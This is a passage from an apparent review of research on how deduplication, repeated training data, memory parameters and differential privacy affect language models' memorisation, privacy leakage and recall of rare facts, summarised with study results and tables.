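Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, argue against changing the mix of facts because doing so can introduce new biases. Instead, they change what the model learns from each fact. In their account, a model hallucinates about a rare fact when it gives a low probability to the true answer and a high probability to a false answer that is common for that kind of question. For example, a model trained on many mentions of one brand's red shoes may predict "red" for every brand's shoes.

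The method has three steps.

1. Ask the model many questions of each kind and collect the 20 false answers that it favours most.
2. Pair the true answer to each question with five false ones drawn at random from this list.
3. Train the model to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the false one, while continuing ordinary next-token training on the true answer.

For each pair, the training minimises

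loss = −log σ(β × (G_true − G_false)) + λ × ordinary prediction loss

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the formula for invented references, G is the change in an answer's log probability since this training began, and β and λ set the strength of the two parts. A model can lower the first part by making the false answer less likely without learning the true one, so the ordinary loss is essential.

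The table shows accuracy on PopQA, the set of questions about mostly obscure entities that Gu and colleagues used.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary loss only | Comparison of answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.05% | 29.97% | 9.67% | 37.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.32% | 38.53% | 13.08% | 48.61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.66% | 13.40% | 15.68% | 50.16% |

For the two Qwen models, adding the comparison to ordinary training on the same amount of data raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. The gain for Llama was much larger, but ordinary training made it worse at the questions, which suggests the settings did not suit it.

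Liu and colleagues trained the models on the PopQA questions themselves, repeated three times, so the scores mostly measure how well the models stored facts they had just been trained on. Even so, the smallest model got more than 60% of the answers wrong. The results do not show that the method reduces hallucination about facts outside the training set. Some general abilities also declined. Qwen3-4B lost 5.7 percentage points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 2.7 on school mathematics problems, although it gained 2.8 on a harder mathematics test.

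Liu and colleagues argue that models often retain a trace of the correct answer. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, a model ranked "Yungay Province" 29th among its 50 most likely answers, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. This is weak evidence because the answer repeats the name in the question, and many provinces share a name with their capital.

### Storing rare facts separately

Another way to avoid dropping facts is to give rare ones their own parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), by Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple, combines a small language model with a large memory bank. The model loads only the part of the bank that fits the topic.

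The bank of parameter blocks is built by sorting 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters of similar content, then splitting each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and so on for four levels. Each cluster can have its own block. During training, a document updates only the small model and the blocks for its own clusters. The deepest level has 65,536 clusters, so a fact that occurs in only one of them can make up a far larger share of the text for that block than of the whole corpus. Unrelated documents also can't overwrite what the block has stored.

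Memory parameters help most with rare facts. Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements and sorted the elements by how often they occurred in the training data. For the rarest group of about 24 elements, an ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters was right 17% of the time, compared with 83% when it had memory parameters equal to about 10% of its size. The gains were smaller across seven more general tests that require specific knowledge, from 34.1% to 40.3% for a model with 160 million parameters and from 40.9% to 45.9% for one with 410 million.

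These gains require much more storage. The model with 160 million parameters loads only 18 million extra parameters for each question, but it takes them from a bank of 4.6 billion, nearly 30 times its own size. Training the model and the bank together takes up to 1.7 times as much computing as training the model alone. The model also has to use the question's wording to choose the right block, and a short question about an obscure person may give little indication of the topic.

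## Comparisons of whole training runs with and without repeated text

The trials above measured how well models learned chosen facts, but developers deciding whether to deduplicate a corpus usually look at whole training runs that differ mainly in how much of the text repeats. In these comparisons, going through an entire corpus up to four times does little harm, but repeating a small part of it about a hundred times can waste a third of the computing. The studies mostly measure average prediction loss and general benchmark scores, so they are much better evidence about a model's overall quality than about its recall of rare facts.

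### Original and deduplicated web text

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4 corpus, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. They compared the models' perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

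Removing repeated passages lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text by almost 3 points, even though the model was trained on less text. For comparison, repeated runs of a smaller model differed by about 1 point. On C4's own test examples, deduplication made little difference when the example had no near-duplicate in the training data. When it had one, the models trained on deduplicated text did much worse, because the other model had been trained on nearly the same text as the test example.

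*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) found the same effect. Models trained on a deduplicated version of C4 had a higher loss on ordinary C4 text.

The clearest benefit of deduplication was that models copied less text from their training data. Lee and colleagues measured how much of each model's unprompted output consisted of copied sequences of at least 50 tokens.

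| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Without near-duplicate documents | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication cut copying by a factor of ten or more after one epoch. The second epoch, which repeats every document, raised copying slightly in both deduplicated models. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports a test of these models on passages that recurred in the original C4. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies but not of passages with more, possibly because the software had missed some of their near-copies.

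### Repeating the whole corpus

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to study the effect of reusing text when developers run out of new text. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on the same 44 billion tokens had a final loss on unseen text only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

They describe the declining value of repetition with the formula

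D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant R*, which they estimated from their training runs, is about 15. At four epochs, R is 3 and D′ is about 3.7 times U, so the repeated text is worth about 7% less than the same amount of new text. However long training continues, D′ cannot exceed 16 times U.

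The table compares this formula with benchmark scores for models with 2.8 billion parameters. Each model trained on 55 billion tokens in total, so more epochs meant fewer distinct tokens. The scores are averages over 19 tasks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Epochs | Distinct tokens | Value in epochs of new text | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 billion | 1 | 20.9 |
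| 4 | 14 billion | 3.7 | 20.6 |
| 14 | 4 billion | 9.7 | 19.2 |
| 44 | 1.25 billion | 15.1 | 14.1 |

The formula is too optimistic for the last row, because loss on unseen text starts to rise partway through such long repetition.

Training for four epochs shows the model every fact in the corpus at least four times, with almost no increase in loss compared with training on unrepeated text. But a developer who repeats 44 billion tokens when 178 billion are available leaves out every fact that occurs only in the other 134 billion, even if the loss hardly changes. A developer who has no more text doesn't face this tradeoff.

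Muennighoff and colleagues also tested deduplication and found that it did not improve the average score on the 19 tasks. They removed every example that shared a 100-character passage with another, which left 21 billion tokens, and trained on these four times to reach the planned 84 billion. The test does not isolate the effect of removing copies, because it replaced the corpus's natural repetition with four passes through all the remaining text. Filtering was more effective on a noisier corpus.

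### Repeating a small part many times

Heavy repetition of a small part of the corpus is much more harmful. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In their main experiments, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once and 10% from a small set that they repeated. When that set was 0.1% of the training data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters predicted new text about as well as a model half its size.

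Repeating a larger set a few times did little damage, and so did repeating a tiny set thousands of times. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the middle of the range is worst because the model can memorize the repeated text there, but only by using a lot of its capacity. They support this with a rough calculation. A model with 800 million parameters has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has about 2.2. If the larger model predicts the repeated 10% perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours the change even though the model gets worse at all other text.

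The damage was greatest at about the point where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. Repeating documents enough to make a model store their facts may therefore also harm the model most. But a model must store far more information to recite a document than to recall one birthday from it, so repeating facts in short or varied text could do much less harm.

Repeated training data also damaged models' ability to copy from earlier in the same text. Hernandez and colleagues tested this with a paragraph from *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated data made up 3% of training, the most damaging number of repeats reduced the effective size of some models by a factor of three on this test, but by at most 15% on ordinary text. In a very small model, repeated training data lowered the probability of completing "Potters" correctly late in the paragraph from over 97% to under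 4%, although the name had already appeared. A model that answers from a document in its prompt must copy names and dates in the same way. Repeated training data could therefore cause factual errors even when the right answer is in the prompt, though the experiment did not test question answering.

A model's advantage on repeated text can also be short-lived. When Hernandez and colleagues took a model trained with repeated text and continued training it on computer code, it soon lost most of this advantage, but it still learned code less well than a model trained without the repetition.

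### How many copies do the most damage

All of these models trained on the same number of tokens, so the small ones had far more text per parameter than the large ones. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues repeated the experiment with training lengths that grew with model size in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. The standard length was 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for minimizing loss with a given amount of computing, and they also tried lengths from a quarter to four times that.

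Repeated documents always made up 10% of the tokens, so more copies of each meant fewer different documents in the repeated set. The researchers shuffled the copies among the other documents and measured loss on about 150 million tokens of text that was not in the training data.

At every model size, the loss was highest at an intermediate number of copies. The maximum was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss without repetition, which sounds minor, but reducing the loss by a few percent takes a lot of computing. To convert one into the other, Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to six models trained without repetition:

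L(C) = 2.365 + 664,700 × C^(−0.317)

Here L is the loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A model with 344 million parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations at the standard training length. The curve gives a loss of 2.93 for that many operations and 3.01 for two thirds as many. So if repetition raises the loss from 2.93 to 3.01, an increase of only 2.6%, it has wasted about a third of the computing.

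This happened to the largest model at its worst repeat count. If the copies had merely been useless, the waste should have been closer to 10%, so they must have interfered with what the model learned from the other text.

The most harmful number of copies fell as models grew, approximately as

copies = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ ÷ N^0.96

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large is therefore most vulnerable to about a ninth as many copies, of a much larger set of documents.

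### One run in documents and copies

If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the model with 344 million parameters trains on the equivalent of 6.9 million documents. Without repetition, these are all different. In the most harmful configuration, 6.2 million documents appear once and about 4,500 appear 155 times each, so the copies replace nearly 700,000 other documents.

The table gives the same conversion for four model sizes. The number of copies in the two middle rows comes from the fitted formula.

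| Parameters | Documents' worth of text | Most harmful number of copies | Different documents repeated | Computing wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 680,000 | 1,400 | 50 | 19% |
| 93 million | 1.9 million | 520 | 360 | 21% |
| 153 million | 3.1 million | 320 | 950 | 26% |
| 344 million | 6.9 million | 155 | 4,500 | 33% |

The repetition clearly hurts overall performance, but its effect on factual recall is less clear. If each of the 700,000 displaced documents states one fact found nowhere else, the repetition removes 700,000 facts from the training data. However, the model would probably have stored few of them after a single exposure, while 155 exposures might be enough to store many of the facts in the 4,500 repeated documents. The model could therefore predict text worse and still recall more facts. Chudnovsky and colleagues measured only loss, so their results do not show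 whether this happens.

### Why the damage exceeds the share of copies

Lack of storage space may not fully explain the damage. At a loss of 2.93, or about 4.2 bits per token, memorizing the 4.5 million tokens in the repeated set word for word would take about 19 million bits. At the 1 to 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the model can store 340 to 690 million bits, so the repeated text would fill only about 3% to 6% of its capacity. This estimate is rough, since capacity measured on biographies may not carry over to ordinary prose, but it is much smaller than the third of the computing that was wasted.

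Chudnovsky and colleagues offer another explanation, based on linear regression, which predicts a number by adding up weighted features. The model is given only some of the features that affect the outcome. Across many different examples, the effects of the hidden features largely cancel out. But all copies of an example share the same hidden features, so the model wrongly attributes their effects to the features it is given, and each copy increases this error. The error on new examples is again highest at an intermediate number of copies. With very few copies, the repeated examples have little influence on the model, and with very many, there are so few different examples that the model can fit them with little effect on its other predictions.

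This simple model has the same peak, so the effect does not seem to depend on the design of language models. But the shared peak doesn't prove that the same mechanism causes the effect in language models.

The formula for the most harmful number of copies is also risky to apply to large models. It gives two copies for a model with 30 billion parameters and one copy, meaning no repetition, at about 62 billion, so the trend must stop holding somewhere above the sizes tested. Hernandez and colleagues' results similarly implied that showing text just twice could harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters, though they expected longer training to reduce the damage.

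Chudnovsky and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and always repeated 10% of the tokens. The evidence is stronger for a consistent peak across model sizes and training lengths than for the exact figure of a third.

### Reworded copies in larger models

Developers could try to avoid this damage by rewriting documents instead of copying them. But this may help less as models grow, because Kazdan and colleagues found that translations and copies have more similar effects on more capable models.

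They found the same for documents in which they had deleted some words or changed letters and capitalization. The effect strengthened during training and appeared after fewer steps in larger models.

In their theory, a number ρ describes how similar the effects of two versions of the same content are, from 0 for no more similar than unrelated documents to 1 for exact copies. Then n versions of one document are worth about

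n ÷ (1 + ρ × (n − 1))

independent documents. Ten versions are worth 5.3 documents if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.8 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ rises as models improve, the same set of rewritten documents becomes less valuable.

Larger corpora also contain more documents with similar meanings. Kazdan and colleagues turned about 190 million documents from deduplicated FineWeb-Edu into vectors and measured the distance from each to its nearest neighbour. In samples above a certain size, this distance shrank faster than expected from the trend in smaller samples. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster shrinking appeared at about a tenth of that sample size, which suggests that generated text is less varied.

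To estimate how much repetition harms training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from a limited pool, so some were repeated. A small pool hardly affected the smallest models but considerably raised the loss of the largest ones. A developer who tests a corpus only on small models could therefore miss the problem. These runs used exact copies as a stand-in for documents with the same meaning, because the models were too small to recognise such documents. Kazdan and colleagues call this a worst case. They have shown that larger models process reworded text more like a copy, but they haven't measured how much training on reworded text harms those models.

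Rewriting a text can help a model learn facts even if the new version affects the parameters in much the same way as the original. Two texts that state the same birthday should change the parameters in similar ways if both are to strengthen that fact. In the Kimi team's trial with an early version of a trillion-parameter model, training on ten rewritten versions led to more correct answers than ten passes through the original, but only slightly more than training on one rewritten version. The experiments on ρ did not include ordinary paraphrases, so they do not show how similarly those ten versions affected the model.

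### Deduplicating across the whole web

Common Crawl publishes snapshots of the web, and the same page often appears in many of them. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, compared two ways of deduplicating 96 of these snapshots. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens sampled from each deduplicated dataset.

Deduplicating across all the snapshots reduced the text from about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but hardly improved benchmark scores. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better and left 20 trillion tokens, although a page could still appear up to 96 times, once per snapshot.

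To find out why, they looked at a snapshot from 2013. They had deduplicated from the newest snapshot backwards, so a page from 2013 survived only if no later snapshot contained a near-copy. About 10% of the text survived. A model trained on this text scored worse than one trained on the removed text, which had been deduplicated separately. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. Good pages had probably stayed online longer, so later copies replaced them.

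Deduplication across snapshots kept a later copy of the good pages, but it gave a useful page that had stayed online for ten years the same weight as a list of keywords that had appeared once. Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 copies can be harmful.

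However, this comparison provides little evidence about the effects of repeating a page many times. A sample of 350 billion tokens is less than 2% of 20 trillion, so even a page found in all 96 snapshots would appear only 1.7 times in the sample on average. The models' training samples differed mainly in which pages they were likely to include. A page found in all 96 snapshots would appear 96 times in the full 20 trillion tokens, so the damage that Chudnovsky and colleagues measured could be relevant to a model trained on all of them.

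Penedo and colleagues deduplicated *FineWeb2*, which covers languages other than English, across all snapshots and then restored some of the copies. They set the number of copies in three steps.

1. They grouped documents by their original number of copies and measured what share of each group their quality filters rejected.
2. The group with the lowest rejection rate received a weight of ten, so each of its documents appeared ten times. Groups with above-average rejection rates received a weight of one.
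3. The remaining groups received weights in between.

One study tested the effects of deduplicating text and then restoring copies by training a separate model for each of nine languages. Deduplication generally improved the scores, but by very different amounts across languages. Restoring copies also helped, even in languages where deduplication had made little difference.

The scheme could still be bad for learning rare facts. Documents without duplicates usually receive a weight of one, because the filters reject them more often than average. When better-rated documents are repeated up to ten times, a fact found on only one page makes up a smaller share of the training text. Better text overall may justify this, but benchmark scores would hardly reflect the effect on rare facts.

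### What these runs leave open about facts

Average loss is too coarse to detect most changes in factual recall. If a model forgets a million birthdays, each needed in one of every 10 billion predictions, and its loss on those predictions rises by 8.5 bits, its average loss rises by only 0.00085 bits. That is about 0.02% of a loss of 4.2 bits, far less than the differences in these studies. A change to the data could therefore make a model forget a million rare facts and still lower its average loss.

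General benchmarks have a similar weakness. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compares deduplication methods by how well the resulting models predict varied text, guess the last word of a passage, and choose sensible continuations or solutions to everyday problems. The tests for the English FineWeb include science and general knowledge, but mostly things that many documents explain. They are also multiple-choice, so a model can pick a wrong answer but cannot invent a person or a date. The tests for *FineWeb2* include general knowledge, but the main score averages it with reading comprehension, language understanding and common sense.

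Lee and colleagues point out that answering questions without access to documents requires memorization, and acknowledge that they did not investigate the drawbacks of deduplication. They also warn that deduplication can remove a repeated attribution, such as the name of a source, while leaving the content it belongs to.

*Primus* (2025) comes closer to testing factual knowledge. Its developers selected 1.21 billion tokens of web text about cybersecurity and deduplicated them to 0.23 billion. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, which could already follow instructions, on the deduplicated text for two epochs. They also trained the same model on 0.23 billion tokens sampled from the selection before deduplication. The model trained on deduplicated text scored significantly higher on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

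Greater coverage probably explains much of this result, because the two sets were the same size but the deduplicated one contained more distinct pages. The result supports deduplication for a developer who can do only a fixed amount of training. It does not show that removing copies helps a model learn the facts on the pages whose copies were removed. The comparison also did not include a model trained on all 1.21 billion tokens, and the questions don't measure how often a model invents an answer.

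The Pythia models allow a more direct test of factual recall because the family includes pairs trained on the same corpus with and without deduplication. Researchers could ask both models in a pair about rare facts and group the questions by how many copies of the supporting text deduplication removed. If losing copies harms recall, the deduplicated model should do worse on the facts that lost the most copies. It might do better on facts that lost none, because those make up a larger share of its training text. Averaging over all the questions could hide both effects.

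## Measured side effects: copied text, privacy and over-represented facts

Repeating text in the training data makes a model more likely to recite it, including any private details. Training methods that limit this make models worse at learning facts. A very frequent association can also lead to a wrong answer even when the model has learned the right one.

### Copying and the number of copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues tested the GPT-Neo family, with up to 6 billion parameters, on passages from its training data. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, prompted with the text before it, produced the next 50 tokens exactly. A random sample would contain few heavily repeated passages, so the researchers drew 1,000 passages for each range of copy counts, up to about 900 copies.

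The share of passages that could be extracted rose by about the same amount each time the number of copies doubled. Models seldom reproduced passages with only a few copies, but the researchers found no number of copies that was completely safe. A model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of the test passages. GPT-2 XL, a model of similar size that OpenAI trained on different text, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases. Most of the 40% must therefore come from memorization rather than good guessing.

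Making the model ten times as large added 19 percentage points to the share of passages it completed. Longer prompts also raised that share, which for the largest model went from 33% after 50 tokens of the original text to 65% after 450. A check that uses short prompts can therefore miss much of what a model has memorized.

These tests show the worst case, because an outsider often doesn't have the true beginning of a passage. At about the same time, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel studied how often models emit memorized text as duplication increases, to explain why attacks that extract training data succeed. They concluded that deduplication reduces privacy risks (*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, 2022).

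Removing repeated passages from training data reduces how much of it models copy. Lee and colleagues found this for text that models write without a prompt. Carlini and colleagues prompted the same models with passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus. The model trained on that corpus reproduced 3.6% of them, and the model trained without repeated passages reproduced 1.2%.

Memorization also depends on the type of model. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized 3.5% of the passages that had 100 copies in its training data, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The comparison is rough, because T5 had to fill in missing words instead of continuing a text, and the two models had different training data. Still, Miao and Kearns got their largest reduction in hallucination with T5, and a low rate of copying in T5 would be weak evidence about the risk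 in models like GPT-Neo.

### Near-copies and paraphrases

Slightly altered copies also add to memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured this effect by inserting invented 100-token passages into training data.

1. They flipped a coin for each passage to decide whether to insert it, together with several altered versions, or to leave it out.
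2. They continued the pretraining of an existing model on this data.
3. They tested how well the model's probabilities revealed which of the original passages it had seen.
4. They repeated the experiment with exact copies, to find how many of those would make the passages equally easy to detect.

The result is the number of exact copies that one altered version is equivalent to. The first two rows of the table cover four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the other rows cover only GPT-Neo 1.3B.

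| Altered version | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A lightly altered version can count for about 0.8 of an exact copy, while a paraphrase counts for a third or less. Shared wording seems to explain most of the effect of paraphrases. GPT-4o's paraphrases kept an average of 29 four-token sequences from the original, and Llama's kept about 8. A version with 15 tokens replaced at random, which garbles the meaning, still counted for 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any of the paraphrases.

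Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may depend more on meaning. Kazdan and colleagues' results on translations give some reason to expect this, but their study did not measure copying, so the low values for paraphrases remain the best direct evidence.

Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. For passages that still had about 1,000 exact copies, they found an average of about 4,000 further versions that differed by no more than 14 edits. Removing every version that shares 50 consecutive tokens with the passage would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. Most passages have far fewer copies, but more than 700,000 sequences in the corpus occur at least 1,000 times.

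Some of the near-copies are Wikipedia articles about French communes. Like the rowing club's pages, these articles follow one template and differ only in the name and a few details.

### Recalling a fact and exposing a private one

Paraphrasing lets a developer repeat a fact in the training data with less copying. Shilov and colleagues measured that ten paraphrases by GPT-4o add as much memorization of the original passage as 3.4 exact copies, and ten by Llama add as much as 1.3. Paraphrasing also led to somewhat better recall than exact copying in the Kimi team's trial, so it looks like the better choice for a developer worried about reproducing copyrighted text.

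Deduplication offers much less protection for private facts than for copied text. A home address is private in any wording, so a model that can answer questions about the address exposes it even without reciting the source.

Varied wording in training data could make a private fact easier to obtain. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, it let a model retrieve facts from a person's name alone, and an outsider seeking private information is more likely to have the name than the original document. Allen-Zhu and Li did not study attacks, so this risk is an inference from how their models stored facts.

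A developer can avoid much of the privacy problem by choosing which facts to repeat. Extra copies of encyclopedia entries expose little that isn't already public, and they reduce the share of all other text, including private details. Methods that favor rare facts in general are riskier. Ilse Varrando's birthday comes from an encyclopedia and Anna Lisk's from a club page, but a rule that selects text by its prediction loss doesn't take the source into account. Software that removes personal information before training misses some of it, partly because what counts as private depends on the context.

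Wei and colleagues and Gu and colleagues found that memorization and the learning of facts both depend on a text's share of the corpus. Enlarging the corpus reduces that share, which protects private text but also makes useful facts harder to learn.

### Limiting the influence of each example

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can affect the result of training. Suppose that a developer trains a model twice, once with a given example and once without it. For any set of possible models, the guarantee requires that

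probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. Training involves randomness, so each probability is the chance that the finished model belongs to the set. The number δ allows a small chance that the guarantee fails. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. If ε is 0, the example can make almost no difference. If ε is 2, it can make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. With an ε of 8 the factor is about 3,000, and with 16 it is about 9 million. These are worst-case limits, and the actual effect of an example may be much smaller.

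Developers usually achieve the guarantee by changing how the model learns from each batch. The software calculates how each example would adjust the parameters to improve the model's prediction of it. It shrinks any adjustment larger than a set limit, adds them all up, and adds random noise to the total. The noise hides a single example's contribution, but a pattern that occurs in many examples can still stand out.

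Repetition therefore weakens the protection. If a fact occurs in k examples, the privacy budget for all of them together is about k × ε. With an ε of 2, five copies raise the factor from 7.4 (e²) to about 22,000 (e¹⁰). Carlini and colleagues describe differential privacy as ineffective against memorization of highly duplicated data.

A model trained this way should have trouble learning rare facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that it makes more false statements rather than leaving those facts out.

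### Private training and false statements

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI and 231 on science that were created after GPT-J's training data ended. They then gave the model each title and had it write the article. They scored the results with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into claims and check each one against the real article. The score is the share of claims that the article supports.

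| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores by 4 to 5 points. With an ε of 8, about a third of this gain remained on the science articles and none on the AI articles. The gain was probably larger on the science articles because other pretraining text already covered some of their topics. The shortfalls from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except on the AI articles with an ε of 16.

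After private fine-tuning, for example, GPT-J described AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to improve algorithms, as a shooter video game. After ordinary fine-tuning, it also got AlphaEvolve wrong, describing it as a tool for generating molecular structures.

Five computer science students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics. Where both models scored at least 50% on the automatic check, the students found support in the source for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's (ε = 16). Their judgments of individual claims often differed from the automatic checker's, but both methods showed more hallucination after private training.

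The private model often had a lower prediction loss on science articles than the ordinary model did, but a larger share of the claims in the articles it wrote were unsupported. This is evidence that average loss is a poor guide to factual accuracy.

The added noise seems to cause errors by spreading probability over more words. On the new articles, it also changed which words the model ranked highest. On 250 articles from GPT-J's original training data, the ranking stayed largely the same, and the hallucination rate did not change significantly. Private fine-tuning thus interfered with learning new facts without noticeably damaging old ones.

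The gaps were larger for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start (ε = 2). Ramesh and colleagues compared it with three ordinary Gemma models and with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. The last column covers a sample of older Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Parameters | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma | 1 billion | 43.2% | 39.5% | 22.0% |
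| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 51.9% | 50.4% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 49.4% | 50.3% | 28.7% |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 49.6% | 51.4% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 27.7% | 39.1% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL on the science articles, even though those articles are newer than GPT-2 XL and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

No model in the table differs from VaultGemma only in privacy. Gemma 2 had the same mix of training data but is twice the size, and Gemma 3 is the same size but had a different mix. Private training also needs very large batches, about 500,000 examples each for VaultGemma, which makes it computationally inefficient. Some of the gap may come from these differences. The fine-tuning experiment is better controlled, and its effects are smaller.

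### When no number of repetitions is enough

Extra repetition could in theory make up for the noise. To measure how much repetition this would take, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts such as "the capital of zephyria is mordath". Each fact occurred 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per epoch, with five facts at each frequency, and training ran for 15 epochs. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

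Without noise, the pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 occurrences per epoch. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those with 900 exposures over the whole run. GPT-2 trained from random parameters needed 30 occurrences per epoch at an ε of 1,311 and learned nothing at any lower ε. For the pretrained model at an ε of 1,311, Ramesh and colleagues give the threshold as 30 in one passage and 7 in another. The lower figure fits better with their statement that pretraining made the facts easier to learn.

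A privacy budget (ε) of 1,311 is far too large to guarantee meaningful privacy, so the noise interfered with learning before it offered useful protection. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to large models, though. The training set had only 580 sentences per epoch, in batches of about 64. The software adds noise once per batch, so the same noise would obscure a fact less in a much larger batch, if the fact made up the same share of the text. VaultGemma learned a good deal with an ε of 2.

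Still, the experiment shows why privacy and recall are hard to combine for rare facts. Repeating a fact in enough examples to overcome the noise also makes its privacy guarantee much weaker.

### Wrong answers from frequent associations

Repetition can also cause errors about facts that a model has stored. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of asking a model which physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi. The model may answer Einstein because so much text links him to relativity. Some researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, in which a common association crowds out a rarer fact that the model has also stored.

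Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 questions of this kind about pairs of similar scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. The models made many of these errors despite answering correctly when asked about the deciding fact alone, so missing knowledge cannot explain those errors.

They attribute the errors to frequency. In their theory, if the wrong association is more common in the training data than the right one, the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability. But they derive this by assuming that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two associations, which is close to assuming the result. In practice, the best model overcame the association in more than 97% of cases. Their questions also don't isolate frequency, because famous scientists differ from obscure ones in many other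 ways.

In a controlled experiment on this problem, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026, *When the Wrong Key Wins*) invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. Some sentences linked the people to two research institutions. One person in each pair appeared often with the first institution and seldom with the second, and the other had the opposite pattern. The rare link always occurred twice, and the frequent one 2 to 28 times. The remaining sentences stated neutral facts, so that every person had the same amount of text.

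The researchers then gave the model biographies of both people and asked which one fit a description. Both biographies named the same institution, so it could not help distinguish them, but other facts in the prompt settled the answer. If training frequency had no effect, the model's answers would not depend on which of the two institutions the biographies named.

It did matter, and it mattered more as the frequencies moved apart. The table shows how much the model's preference for the wrong person changed when the prompt named the institution often linked to that person instead of the other institution. Tong and colleagues measured it as a difference in average log probability per token of the name. Each figure is the mean of three runs.

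| Occurrences of the frequent link | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 28 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |

At 28 occurrences, naming the misleading institution raised the wrong name's relative probability by a factor of about 1.8 per token in Ministral, but only about 1.07 in Llama. The trend was upward in all nine runs. This is good evidence that relative frequency alone can shift a model's answers, although it is hard to predict by how much.

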